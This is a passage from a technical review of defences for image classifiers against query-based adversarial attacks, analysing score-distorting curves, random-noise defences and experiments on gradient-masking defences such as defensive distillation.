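Confidence here means the highest softmax probability. The target comes from temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all the logits by a constant chosen on separate images, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Chen and colleagues set β to 5.

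The two terms can conflict. When the top two logits differ by 1, the highest probability cannot exceed 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.731, whatever the other logits are. But when the top two logits of an undefended ten-class network differ by 5, its confidence is at least 0.943. AAA cannot reduce that margin to 1 and keep the confidence near its original value. Chen and colleagues call the changes slight, and their defended network's confidence scores were more accurate on average, but an individual user may still receive a noticeably different score.

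The linear curve has sudden drops at the ends of its intervals, which could give the defence away. The sine version removes them by showing

m_shown = m − ατ sin(2π(m − A)/τ),

a simplified form of the published formula, with α = 0.7. For τ = 6, the shown margin equals the true one at 0, 3 and 6. As the true margin falls from 6, the shown margin falls even faster, to about 0.2 at a true margin of 4.3. It then rises to 5.8 at a true margin of 1.7 before falling to zero at the boundary. An attacker who follows it downwards gets stuck near 4.3.

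### Breaking the curve into two branches

Fu and colleagues found a weakness in both versions of AAA. Wherever the curve rises or falls steadily, it misleads an attacker in only one direction, either when lowering the shown margin or when raising it, so an attacker who gets stuck can switch to the other. Their Dashed Line Defense breaks the curve into many short pieces so that neither direction is reliable.

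Let r be the distance of the true margin above the bottom of its interval, B = ⌊m/τ⌋τ. The defence shows one of two values:

- upper branch: B + hτ + (1 − h) r
- lower branch: B + hτ − h r

On the upper branch, a smaller true margin gives a smaller shown margin. On the lower branch it gives a larger one. A fixed set of narrow stripes determines which branch applies. In the published settings, τ is 6, h is 0.3, and the branch changes whenever the true margin moves by 0.12. The table compares the three curves, leaving out AAA's adjustment for confidence:

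| True margin | AAA, linear | AAA, sine | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.36 | 0.30 |
| 4.9 | 1.1 | 1.06 | 5.23 |
| 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.64 | 2.50 |

Within an interval, lower-branch values are never above upper-branch ones. An attacker trying to reduce the margin will therefore readily accept a point on the lower branch, such as the true margin of 4.0 that appears as 0.60. Every smaller true margin in the same interval then looks worse. The attacker can escape by jumping out of the interval, or avoid getting stuck by landing on the upper branch at every step.

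Fu and colleagues prove this for a variant that picks the upper branch at random with probability p. Suppose no step changes the true margin by ε or more, and the attack starts from a margin of at least τ. An attacker who accepts only steps that lower the shown margin then succeeds with probability at most p^⌊(τ − ε)/ε⌋, even with unlimited queries. For τ = 6 and p = ½, the limit is 1 in 32 when ε = 1 and 1 in 2,048 when ε = 0.5.

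The theorem covers only one search rule, applied to the shown margin, so it is weaker than the phrase "unlimited queries" suggests. An attacker with unlimited queries can ignore the scores and use the labels to find the decision boundary, which has not changed.

The actual defence uses fixed stripes because an attacker could repeat a query to the random variant until two different answers appeared. The larger answer must come from the upper branch, and the attacker could then follow that branch down.

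### Turning the gradient aside

AAA's margin curve and the Dashed Line Defense both replace the margin m(x) with a function of it, D(m(x)). Wherever D has a slope, the chain rule gives the gradient of the shown margin as D′(m)∇m, which is the true gradient multiplied by a number. The two gradients therefore lie along the same line and can differ only in length and sign. An attacker who estimates the shown gradient learns that line and may only need to find out which way to move along it.

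Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, try to change the line itself. Their Gradient Confusion Defense works with the gap between the two highest probabilities. Call the true gap f(x) and the gap that the service shows f̃(x). The defence looks for a set of returned probabilities that minimises the inner product

⟨∇f(x), ∇f̃(x)⟩,

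while the total change to the probabilities stays within a limit of 0.5. The inner product is negative when the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, so minimising it should steer the attacker away from the boundary.

The gradient of f̃ depends on how the returned probabilities change from one image to the next, which the defender cannot know before choosing those probabilities. The defence therefore relies on the assumption that the returned logits respond to changes in the image as the original logits do. The Jacobian matrix J records how much each original logit changes with each colour value. It is used to compute −JᵀJ∇f, the direction in logit space that would oppose the true gradient most strongly, where ∇f is here taken with respect to the logits. A numerical optimiser then searches for probabilities whose gradient lines up with this direction. If the resulting top class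 differs from the original, the defence swaps the probabilities of those two classes so that the label stays the same.

Computing J requires access to the network's internals, which AAA and the Dashed Line Defense do not need. Javeri and colleagues put the extra computing time at about 15%. The defence also distorts the scores users receive about twice as much as the sine version of AAA does, changing the probabilities by a total of 0.58 on average across 1,000 ImageNet photographs. This average exceeds the limit of 0.5, presumably because the defence rescales the probabilities after the optimisation.

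It is doubtful that the defence can reverse the gradient. Raising the top logit always widens the gap between the top two probabilities, and raising any other logit narrows it. This is true of any returned probabilities that keep the same top class, so the defender can change the relative sizes of these effects but not their signs. The true and shown gradients are therefore always less than 90 degrees apart in logit space, although the angle can change when the Jacobian maps them back to pixels.

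Throughout Square Attack runs on ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle between the defended and true gradients stayed around 25 to 28 degrees with the Gradient Confusion Defense, compared with about 8 to 10 degrees with AAA. A small step against a gradient that is 28 degrees off still lowers the true gap.

Two theorems of differing strength support the defence. For attackers who estimate gradients, Javeri and colleagues derive an upper bound on the size of the true gradient after a given number of steps, and show that a negative inner product raises this bound. A higher upper bound does not prove that the attack is slower. Fu and colleagues make the same objection to an earlier analysis of random noise, which they say needed lower bounds.

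For random search, the chance that the attacker misjudges a step is at least the angle between the gradients divided by 180 degrees, minus a correction that shrinks with the step size. Before the correction, this lower bound is about 16% for an angle of 28 degrees and about 28% for 50 degrees, which was common on ImageNet. These errors waste queries, but most of the attacker's decisions could still be right. The theorem does not cover a label-only attacker, who compares labels and never sees f̃.

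### Where the argument stops

The proof applies exactly to the Dashed Line Defense, whose shown gap is always above zero, and to the Gradient Confusion Defense because of its final swap. It applies almost exactly to AAA, whose clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 moved from 94.78% to 94.84%, so a few labels must have changed. With the linear curve, a true gap just below 6 appears as a gap just above zero, so a small error in the optimisation could swap the top two classes. Such errors should rarely affect label-only attackers, because they spend most of their queries near the true boundary, where the shown gap is close to 6.

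The proof would also not apply if the provider refused to answer, for example after a suspicious series of queries, because the attacker would no longer receive the same labels.

Retraining a network or processing its inputs moves the decision boundary, so the protection depends on how far the new boundary is from the image. Suppose the nearest adversarial example lies at an ℓ2 distance of 0.4 from an image and the attacker may go as far as 0.5. If adversarial training moves the boundary out to 0.6, no attack within 0.5 can succeed, whether or not the attacker sees scores. If it moves the boundary to 0.45, an adversarial example still exists within range and a label-only attacker can look for it. Thermometer encoding and PixelDefend also change some labels, so the proof does not cover them. Whatever they do to the gradient, they stop a label-only attacker only to the extent that they push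 the boundary away.

The distance to the decision boundary determines whether an attack can succeed, but the boundary's shape also affects how many queries the attack takes. For example, if a filter rounds colour values to coarse levels, many of the tiny changes in a HopSkipJump probe disappear before the network processes the image. The attacker may then need larger changes in each probe, even if the boundary is no further away.

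With random input processing, the proof fails at its second step, since two runs that send the same queries can get different answers.

Chen and colleagues place decision-based attacks outside AAA's scope, and Fu and colleagues do the same for the Dashed Line Defense. Chen and colleagues also state that AAA does not improve robustness against white-box attackers, and that it would raise a network's score on AutoAttack, a standard set of robustness tests, "in an undesirable manner". Javeri and colleagues restrict their work to score-based attacks, which they consider generally stronger and harder to defend against, though that judgement depends on how many queries an attacker can make.

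## Theory: why random noise disturbs both kinds of attack

If a provider adds fresh random noise to every query, two runs of the same label-only attack can receive different labels, so the earlier proof no longer guarantees that the attack works as well as it would against the undefended network. The noise changes labels mainly near the decision boundary, where decision-based attackers send most of their queries. It also disturbs score-based attacks, because they compare scores that often differ only slightly.

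Random noise makes each of the classifier's answers less reliable, so an attacker needs more queries to learn the same amount. It does not remove nearby adversarial examples, so whether it amounts to a defence depends on how many extra queries the attacker needs.

### Where the noise goes in

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, add random noise to the input, a defence known as RND. When a user sends x, the service classifies x + νv instead, where the entries of v are fresh draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise size ν is the standard deviation of the change to each colour value. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise for Defending Against Query-based Black-Box Attacks*, call the same operation Small Noise Defense. It takes one extra line of code, and they recommend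 a ν of about 0.01 on a colour scale from 0 to 1, or roughly 2.5 steps on the scale from 0 to 255.

Nguyen and colleagues add the noise to the output of a hidden layer h instead. The same noise vector can change the margin a lot or hardly at all, depending on how sensitive the margin is to that layer's output.

A defender can also add noise to the network's outputs. *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (2021) analyses adding a small amount to the outputs of every query. In *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Aithal and Li (2022) add noise only when the network's confidence is low, which they treat as a sign that the input is near the decision boundary, where they expect attackers to query. For ImageNet networks, they add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the logits whenever the confidence is below 0.3. They report that this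 lowers accuracy by about 1% and stops nearly all the attacks they tried, both score-based and label-only. Unlike AAA, this defence can change the label, so it can also affect label-only attackers.

If these are ordinary pre-softmax logits, the margin is the difference between two noisy numbers, and its noise has a standard deviation of about 0.14. An input with a true margin of 0.1 would then get the wrong label 24% of the time. But low confidence is an imperfect sign of a nearby boundary. The second altered cat photograph had a margin of only −0.2 but a confidence of 0.521, so a threshold of 0.3 would leave its scores exact. Two classes can tie at almost 0.5 each, and an attacker working along that part of the boundary would encounter no noise. Such ties are probably less common with 1,000 classes than with three, but an attacker who knows the threshold could look for them.

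### A flat stretch of the margin

Over short distances, the margin of a network is roughly a sloping plane. Suppose it is exactly that:

m(x + δ) = m(x) + g · δ

Here g is the gradient of the margin and G is its length. None of the papers works through this model in full, and the figures from it below were calculated for this report. The model ignores curvature, so it is of little use for long steps, but it describes score-based and label-only attacks in the same terms.

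Only the part of a change that lies along g affects the margin. On a CIFAR-10 image, input noise with ν = 0.01 has a total length of about 0.55, because it changes all 3,072 values, but nearly all of it is perpendicular to g. The movement towards or away from the boundary is νb, where b is a standard normal draw, so it is typically about 0.01 however many values the image has.

HopSkipJump reached a median distance of 0.13 on CIFAR-10. If the boundary is about that far from a typical clean image, it is 13 times as far away as the noise usually moves the image, so the label seldom changes. But a HopSkipJump probe sent at a distance of 8 from the original moves only about 0.00005 towards or away from the boundary. Noise that seldom affects honest users is therefore 200 times as large as the movement the attacker is trying to detect.

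An attacker can compare the scores at x and x + μu, as in the finite-difference estimator. The true change in the margin is Gμa, where a is another normal draw with variance 1. Each query has its own noise, and the two noise draws together act like one that is √2 times as large, so the attacker observes G(μa + √2νb). The steepness G multiplies both terms, so it does not affect the sign.

The attacker misreads the direction of the change when a and μa + √2νb have opposite signs. If we plot a and b as a point in the plane, the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The signs disagree in two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arctan(√2ν/μ), so

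P(wrong sign from scores) = arctan(√2 ν/μ) / π.

A label-only attacker who has placed an image exactly on the boundary needs just one query per probe. The label shows the sign of μa + νb, which gives

P(wrong sign from a label) = arctan(ν/μ) / π.

Averaging many probes still produces a usable direction, since right answers outnumber wrong ones, but it takes more probes. For finite differences, the noise leaves the average estimate unchanged but multiplies the variance of the sideways errors by 1 + 2(ν/μ)², so the attacker needs that many times as many queries to get an equally good direction. For labels, the sideways errors stay the same but the useful part of the estimate shrinks, so the attacker needs 1 + (ν/μ)² times as many queries.

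| ν/μ | Wrong sign, scores | Wrong sign, label on the boundary | Extra queries, scores | Extra queries, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% | 3% | × 1.02 | × 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 15% | × 1.5 | × 1.25 |
| 1 | 30% | 25% | × 3 | × 2 |
| 2 | 39% | 35% | × 9 | × 5 |
| 10 | 48% | 47% | × 201 | × 101 |

At the same ratio, noise hurts the score-based attacker slightly more, but in practice the ratios are seldom the same. NES can use probes of about the same size as the noise, and because it compares x + μu with x − μu, the true difference is twice as large. Its factor is then 1 + (ν/μ)²/2, or 1.5 at ν = μ. This is consistent with Qin and colleagues' finding that NES almost never failed when ν and μ were both 0.01.

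HopSkipJump measures its probe by total length, which must be divided by √n to compare it with ν. At a distance of 8 on CIFAR-10, ν is about 213 times the result. The label is then right 50.15% of the time, and finding an equally good direction would take about 45,000 times as many probes as it would without noise. This shows how badly the attack's usual settings suit a noisy classifier, but it doesn't predict the total number of queries, because a real attacker can make progress with a much worse direction.

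### Random search and lucky readings

Square Attack and SimBA accept or reject one step at a time, so the effect of noise depends on how much each step changes the margin. If the true change is h and the noise gives the margin a standard deviation of s, the attacker gets the direction of the change wrong with probability Φ(−|h| / (√2 s)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z. For input noise in the flat model, s = νG.

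The first altered cat photograph had a margin of 0.7, down from 1.5. With s = 0.4, an attacker who queried each image once would see the margin seem to rise only 8% of the time. If a step lowered the margin by 0.1, the margin would seem to rise 43% of the time. Noise therefore disrupts attacks most when they progress by many small gains.

This calculation assumes that the attacker queries the current image again for each comparison, as Qin and colleagues also assume. Square Attack normally stores the lowest margin measured so far instead, which makes the noise more disruptive. Suppose the attacker has sent 100 queries with images whose true margins are all 1.5. The lowest reading will typically be about 0.5, which is 2.5 standard deviations too low. If the next image has a true margin of 0.7, it has only a 31% chance of giving a reading below 0.5, so the attacker will probably reject a large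 improvement. Byun and colleagues describe attacks getting stuck because of such errors.

One remedy they consider, taken from optimisation with noisy measurements, is to accept a new point only if it beats the old one by some threshold. This rejects many false improvements, but also the small real ones. For label-only attacks, they argue that a high threshold amounts to taking larger probes, which introduce their own errors. In the flat model, raising μ lowers ν/μ, but eventually the probe reaches beyond the stretch where the margin is flat.

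### What the theorems on input noise prove

Qin and colleagues study an attacker who repeatedly estimates a gradient by finite differences and takes a step. They assume that the margin is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it never changes faster than some constant L times the distance moved. After Q + 1 steps, they bound the average squared length of the gradient:

average of ‖∇f_μ,ν‖² ≤ C (ν/μ + √2/2) / √(Q + 1)

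The function f_μ,ν is the margin averaged over the attacker's probes and the defender's noise. The constant is C = 2 L^(5/2) R^(1/2) n^(3/2) / κ^(1/2), where R is the largest ℓ2 perturbation allowed, n is the number of values in the image and κ is the most that averaging over the probes may shift the function. When the gradient is near zero, small steps no longer help the attacker.

To bring the right-hand side down to a fixed level, Q must grow in proportion to (ν/μ + √2/2)². This is (1 + √2ν/μ)² times the Q needed without noise, which is 5.8 times at ν = μ and 229 times at ν = 10μ. The flat model gives 3 and 201. The two models agree closely when ν/μ is large, since both factors grow as 2(ν/μ)².

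The agreement is reassuring, but the theorem alone does not show that noise slows an attack. Fu and colleagues object that "lower bounds were needed, but only upper bounds were obtained". If noise raises the upper bound on the attacker's error from 2 to 12, the true error might be 1 in both cases. A defender needs a lower bound, showing that no attacker of a certain type can get the error below some limit. Reaching a point with zero gradient also does not mean that the attack has succeeded, because the image there may still have its original label.

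Fu and colleagues also consider the assumptions too restrictive, particularly the additional assumption in another theorem that the gradient changes at a limited rate. That objection seems weaker for the result above, which requires only the limit on steepness. Their own theorem for the Dashed Line Defense likewise assumes that a small step changes the scores by a limited amount.

For random search, Qin and colleagues bound the chance that noise reverses the sign of a true change h:

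P(wrong sign) ≤ 2Lν√n / |h|

This is again an upper bound, and it's very loose. For a CIFAR-10 image in the flat model with ν = μ, a typical step has |h| = Lμ, so the bound is about 111, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The true probability for such a step is 24%. Qin and colleagues simplify the bound to 2ν/μ by taking |h| to be about Lμ‖u‖, but that requires the step to point straight along the gradient. Even then, the bound is uninformative once ν reaches half of μ.

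So the claim that ν/μ governs the defence rests more on the direct calculation, and on experiments, than on these inequalities.

### The arctan theorem for feature noise

Nguyen and colleagues come closer to an actual probability. They write the network as f = g ∘ h, where h stands for the layers before the noise and g for those after it. They also use the letters μ and ν for variances. In terms of standard deviations, their theorem is that the probability of the attacker choosing the wrong action rises with

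arctan(−μ / (√2 ν r)), where r = ‖∇_h m‖ / ‖∇_x m‖.

The ratio r compares how steeply the margin changes with the hidden features and with the input, and it equals 1 for input noise. Since arctan(−1/z) equals arctan(z) − π/2 for positive z, arctan(−μ/(√2νr)) equals arctan(√2νr/μ) − π/2. Adding π/2 and dividing by π gives arctan(√2νr/μ)/π, which is the exact probability in the flat model.

If r is 2 and ν = μ, for example, the attacker misreads 39% of the comparisons instead of 30%. Nguyen and colleagues measured how much this steepness varies inside a VGG19 network trained on CIFAR-10. The gradient of the margin averaged 0.842 in length at the fourth layer and 2.514 at the twelfth, so the same noise would disturb the margin about three times as much at the twelfth. They also found that r rose when they moved images one step towards the boundary. An attacker may therefore misread more comparisons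 as the attack progresses.

The arctan can't exceed π/2, so however much noise the defender adds, the chance of an error in a comparison never exceeds one half. AAA can cause errors more often than that for an unsuspecting attacker because it reliably reverses the slope, but an attacker who notices can reverse it back, which doesn't work against random noise.

### Looking for a boundary through noise

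The decision-based attacks need to know where the boundary is as well as which way it faces. Sign-OPT and RayS test a new direction d by querying the point at the shortest distance found so far, r₀. Nguyen and colleagues approximate the margin at that point as

(r₀ − g(d)) × (slope of the margin along d) + (effect of the noise),

where g(d) is the true distance to the boundary. If the noise term outweighs the first one, the label can be wrong. They derive this by extending a linear approximation all the way from the original image to the boundary, which is a long way for such an approximation. But the result only requires the margin to be flat between the query and the boundary nearby.

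In the flat model with input noise, the label is wrong with probability Φ(−t/ν), where t is the straight-line distance from the query to the boundary. Suppose the best distance so far is 3.30, the new direction would reach the boundary at 3.28, and the line meets the boundary at an angle that makes t half of the 0.02 difference. With ν = 0.01, the attacker rejects this better direction 16% of the time. If the improvement were 0.002, the figure would be 46%. Noise can also make RayS record a distance that is too short, and it will then test later directions at that distance and reject good ones.

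Nguyen and colleagues note that there is no formula for the distribution of g(d) when an attacker measures it by bisection through noise. The flat model does give the chance of an error at each query. In the earlier example, the misclassified image is at a distance of 8 and the boundary is at 3.3. The first six queries all land at least 0.05 from the boundary, so if the line meets the boundary at a right angle and ν is 0.01, their labels are almost certainly correct.

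| Query | Position | Distance to boundary | Chance of a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3.3125 | 1.25ν | 11% |
| 8 | 3.2813 | 1.88ν | 3% |
| 9 | 3.2969 | 0.31ν | 38% |
| 10 | 3.3047 | 0.47ν | 32% |

All ten answers are right only 37% of the time. Bisection never rechecks an answer, so one error permanently excludes the true boundary. If the seventh answer is wrong, the attacker goes on to search between 3.3125 and 3.375 and gets a distance that is about 0.013 too long. An error of this size doesn't matter if the attacker only wants to know whether the boundary is within 5, but it is a serious problem for OPT, which compares distances in two nearly identical directions, and for HopSkipJump, whose bisection aims for a precision of about 0.00005.

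The attacker can repeat each query and take the majority label. At a distance t = ν from the boundary, a single label is right 84% of the time, and 5 repeats make the majority right more than 95% of the time. At t = 0.1ν, a single label is right only 54% of the time, and the same reliability takes about 420 repeats. From there, each halving of the distance roughly quadruples the number of repeats. At a distance of 0.00005 with ν = 0.01, one reliable label would take about 170,000 queries, or about $400 at the price Clarifai once charged.

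Byun and colleagues measured how often noise changes the labels that attackers see. They ran four decision-based attacks against a CIFAR-10 network and compared the noisy label of every query with the label it would have received without noise. The labels differed for 22% of the queries on average with ν = 0.001 and for 25% with ν = 0.01. On clean images the figures were 0.2% and 2.1%. Ten times as much noise hardly changed the rate during attacks, plausibly because the attacks move towards the boundary until the noise stops them, and so get closer when there is less noise.

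### Why averaging defeats some randomised defences

Athalye and colleagues broke randomised defences by averaging. Their result is mostly compatible with the idea that a little random noise can protect a classifier, because averaging requires repeated evaluations, which some attackers can make more easily than others.

For one draw of the noise, a white-box attacker gets the slope for every colour value from a single backward pass through the network. In the flat model this slope is exactly g whatever the noise, so there is no error to average away. A real network is curved and its gradient varies from draw to draw, but the attacker can average over as many draws as they like, which only takes more computing time. They can also delete the line of code that adds the noise. Byun and colleagues accept that noise this small does not stop white-box attacks.

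A query attacker gets one label or one set of scores per query. To estimate a slope, they subtract two noisy numbers and divide by a small step size μ, which magnifies the noise. They can reduce the noise by repeating queries and averaging the results, but each repeat uses a query that could have tested a new direction. The protection therefore depends on limiting queries, because an attacker who can query the model freely can average repeated queries without testing fewer directions.

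In a black-box setting, an averaging attack repeats each query M times. Qin and colleagues also derive an upper bound for this attack, which falls as M rises. In slides on the paper, they work out what remains when M goes to infinity, including a term proportional to ν⁴/μ², and conclude that averaging gives the attacker only limited help. The argument isn't convincing, because with unlimited repeats the attacker sees the exact average of the scores over the noise, which is an ordinary function with no randomness. The attacker's task is then the same as against an undefended classifier with those scores. The leftover term seems to come from the inequalities in the proof, and again an upper bound cannot show that the attacker will do badly.

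Byun and colleagues make a different case against averaging. Because a network is nonlinear, the average of its noisy outputs may differ from its output without noise. They illustrate this with F(x) = xᵀx, the sum of the squared entries of x. At x = 0 the true value is 0, but with noise the average is nν², which is about 15 for an ImageNet image with 150,528 values and ν = 0.01. Nguyen and colleagues instead assume that small noise spreads the outputs around the original prediction without shifting their average.

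Even where noise shifts the average score, this may not hinder the attacker, who wants to fool the service as it runs, noise included, and doesn't need to recover the noiseless score. If success means getting the wrong label on average, the averaged function is the right one to attack. The remaining objection, which Byun and colleagues also stress, is that averaging requires repeated queries. How much this matters depends on how many queries the attacker can make.

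### When the defender takes the vote

Randomised smoothing is an older use of Gaussian noise, in which the service classifies many noisy copies of each query and returns the majority label. For a query at t = 0.1ν, a vote over 420 copies returns the right side of the boundary about 95% of the time. Under RND, the attacker would have to send 420 queries to take that vote, but with smoothing the attacker sends only one because the service makes the copies. Qin and colleagues point out that the vote helps the attacker estimate gradients more accurately and also places a heavy computing burden on the provider.

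With enough copies the label becomes almost deterministic, so a label-only attacker again has a fixed boundary to search for. Smoothing instead protects an image by keeping that boundary at a distance. Its designers can prove, for a given image, that no perturbation below a certain ℓ2 length changes the majority label. This proof requires much more noise than Byun and colleagues use. They give a standard deviation of 0.01 for their own defence and at least 0.25 for smoothing, and a network normally needs special training to classify images that noisy.

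A provider therefore can't get both benefits just by averaging out its own noise. The vote steadies the answers most near the boundary, so it makes them steadier for attackers as well as for honest users.

### What the noise costs honest users

A user who sends an image once gets the label for one random draw of the noise. In the flat model, that label is wrong 16% of the time for an image at distance ν from the boundary, 2.3% of the time at 2ν and about 0.1% of the time at 3ν. The lost accuracy therefore comes from the minority of images that already lie close to a boundary. The CIFAR-10 network that Byun and colleagues tested fell from 91.34% accuracy to 90.57% with ν = 0.01 and to 87.56% with ν = 0.02.

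Adding the noise at a different layer does not avoid the trade-off for any single image. Let s be the standard deviation that the noise gives the image's margin. In the flat model, the classifier mislabels a clean image with margin m with probability Φ(−m/s), and an attacker misjudges a step that changes the margin by h with probability Φ(−|h| / (√2 s)). Both probabilities depend on the noise only through s, so feature noise and input noise that produce the same s for an image have the same effect on it.

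The choice of layer can still help across a whole dataset, because s varies from image to image. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the best layer is one where the margin is steep for images with large margins and gentle for images with small ones. The noise then disturbs large-margin images a lot, which they can tolerate, and borderline images only a little. In VGG19 they compared layers at noise levels that would each lower clean accuracy by about 1%, and the deeper layers did better than the input.

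Qin and colleagues fine-tune the network on images with added Gaussian noise so that it tolerates a larger ν. With fine-tuning, they used a ν of 0.05 instead of 0.02. The flat model suggests why this could work. Clean accuracy depends on t/ν, so training that moves the boundary further from ordinary images allows more noise for the same accuracy. The attacker's errors depend on ν/μ, and making the margin less steep does not reduce them, because the slope scales the probe and the noise equally.

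### What counts as success against a random classifier

Nguyen and colleagues describe an attack as successful when the altered image fools the classifier on most queries, but their formula uses the average output. These two criteria can give different results. For example, if an image has a margin of −0.1 on 60% of noise draws and +1 on the other 40%, most of the labels are wrong, but the average margin is +0.34. The criteria always give the same result with the symmetric noise of the flat model, and the difference should rarely matter when the noise is small.

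A bigger difference arises if the attacker needs only one wrong answer. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past an upload filter needs it to fail once, and may be able to keep trying. If the picture lies on the correctly classified side of the boundary at a distance of 2ν, each attempt succeeds with probability 2.3%, so the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 90%. The attacker can submit the same picture each time, without a gradient or a search. An undefended classifier would have classified it correctly every time.

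This trick is practical only near the boundary. An attacker needs about 1,700 attempts for the same chance of success at a distance of 3ν, and about 73,000 at 4ν. With ν = 0.01, these are ℓ2 distances of 0.03 and 0.04, much less than the perturbations of 0.5 or more that experimenters usually allow. The attacker would still have to bring most pictures close to the boundary first, but could stop slightly short of it.

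The criterion also affects how to interpret an experiment. An attack program that stops at the first wrong label will sometimes stop by chance on an image that the classifier labels correctly 98 times out of 100. The attack counts as a success if one error is enough, but under the majority rule it has failed with queries left unused. A defence with random noise can therefore look stronger or weaker in the same set of runs, depending on whether the experimenter queries the final image again.

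## Experiments on defences that hide gradients

If a defence hides the gradient without moving the decision boundary far, gradient attacks should fail against it and attacks that need no gradient should still succeed. Brendel and colleagues tested this in 2017 on defensive distillation, which had at first seemed to stop gradient attacks almost completely.

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation trains two networks of the same design. The first learns from ordinary labels, using a softmax that divides every logit by a constant T. The second learns to reproduce the first network's softmax scores with the same T. At test time the provider sets T back to 1, which multiplies the softmax's inputs by T, so the slope of the cross-entropy loss vanishes, as in the earlier example of logit scaling. The success rate of gradient attacks fell from almost 100% to 0.5%, but it rose again once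 attackers used the gradient of the logits rather than the gradient of the loss.

Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack on distilled networks for CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The attacker saw only the label. They measured the median squared ℓ2 length of the final perturbation, divided by the number of values in the image. On MNIST this was 3.6 × 10⁻³ for the standard network and 4.2 × 10⁻³ for the distilled one. On CIFAR-10 it was 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ for the standard network and 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ for the distilled one. The table converts their results to ordinary ℓ2 lengths and adds two stronger white-box attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, which they ran only on the standard networks.

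| Attack | MNIST, standard | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 5.74 | failed | 0.28 | failed |
| DeepFool | 1.84 | – | 0.13 | – |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.31 | – | 0.15 | – |
| Boundary Attack | 1.68 | 1.81 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

Brendel and colleagues call the perturbations for standard and distilled networks "fairly similar". That is fair for MNIST, where distillation made the perturbations 8% longer, but on CIFAR-10 it made them about half as long again. Distillation retrains the network, so it may have moved the decision boundary a little. Still, the Boundary Attack needed a smaller perturbation on the distilled CIFAR-10 network than FGSM needed on the undefended one.

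The Carlini–Wagner attack had already broken distillation through the logits before the Boundary Attack did. With the Boundary Attack, the attacker doesn't need to know why the gradient vanished, but the attack takes many more queries. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, it ran the network 1.2 million times per image on average before it converged. DeepFool needed 7 runs and 37 gradient computations, and Carlini–Wagner needed 16,000 of each.

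### The defences of ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and the other partly.

Their attacks still followed gradients, which they repaired or approximated. Where a defence contained a step with no usable gradient, they ran that step unchanged to classify the image but replaced it with a smooth substitute to compute the gradient, a method they call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). For random defences, they averaged the gradient over many draws. The count is therefore evidence that obfuscation fails against an informed white-box attacker, but weaker evidence of how label-only attacks would have done.

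Thermometer encoding is the exception, because its designers had also run a black-box test. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their white-box attack. Adversarial examples made on a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, so the attack with less information was more effective. BPDA reduced it to 30%, well below the roughly 50% for adversarial training alone. Athalye and colleagues explain that the network had been trained against a weak attack and could not resist a stronger one.

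The accuracy of the defence that randomly resizes and pads images fell from 32.8% to zero, even when an attack counted as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten. The partly broken defence, Defense-GAN, replaces each input with a similar image from a generative model, and the attack on it succeeded 45% of the time. The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training and kept 47% and 15% accuracy, the second under a smaller perturbation budget.

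### Label smoothing, dropout and transfer attacks

In *Defective Convolutional Networks*, Luo, Cai and colleagues (2019) ran the Boundary Attack on several variants of a ResNet-18, using 500 CIFAR-10 images. One variant used label smoothing, which trains the network to give the right class a probability slightly below 1. The paper cites earlier work that classes label smoothing as gradient masking. Two others used spatial dropout and DropBlock, which switch off groups of neurons at random during training but not afterwards.

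Spatial dropout, label smoothing and DropBlock did not help. The median perturbation, converted to an ℓ2 length, was 0.150 for the standard network, 0.149 with spatial dropout, 0.145 with label smoothing and 0.137 with DropBlock. The boundary therefore seems to have stayed about where it was, although these figures do not show how far each method would have misled a gradient attack.

The researchers' own design permanently switches off a random selection of neurons in the early layers so that the network relies more on shape and less on texture. With 90% of the neurons in those layers off, the median perturbation rose to 0.328. The boundary may be further away, or its shape may make the Boundary Attack's random steps less effective. In a related test, a ResNet-18 with the same share of neurons off had a clean accuracy of 87.68%, against 95.33% for the standard network.

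Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, tested nine more recent defences on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Their strongest attacker has the training images, asks the defended classifier to label them, and trains a substitute network on these labels. The attacker then runs six white-box attacks on the substitute and submits the resulting images to the defended classifier. This attack needs only labels from the defended classifier because it uses the substitute's gradients, which the defence cannot hide.

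On each dataset, seven of the nine defences improved accuracy over an undefended network by less than 25 percentage points. One of these, k-Winner-Take-All, masks gradients with a discontinuous activation function and did about as well as no defence, or slightly worse. Buffer Zones had the best result on CIFAR-10. It has several networks vote on each image and rejects the image unless they all agree. It raised accuracy against one attack by 66.7 points but lowered clean accuracy by 17 points.

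Mahmood and colleagues left out attacks that search by repeated queries, both score-based and decision-based, because earlier work had found that a little randomness defeats them. But they classify only four of the nine defences as transforming inputs at random, so HopSkipJump or RayS could have been informative against the other five, including k-Winner-Take-All.

### A front end that misled the standard tests

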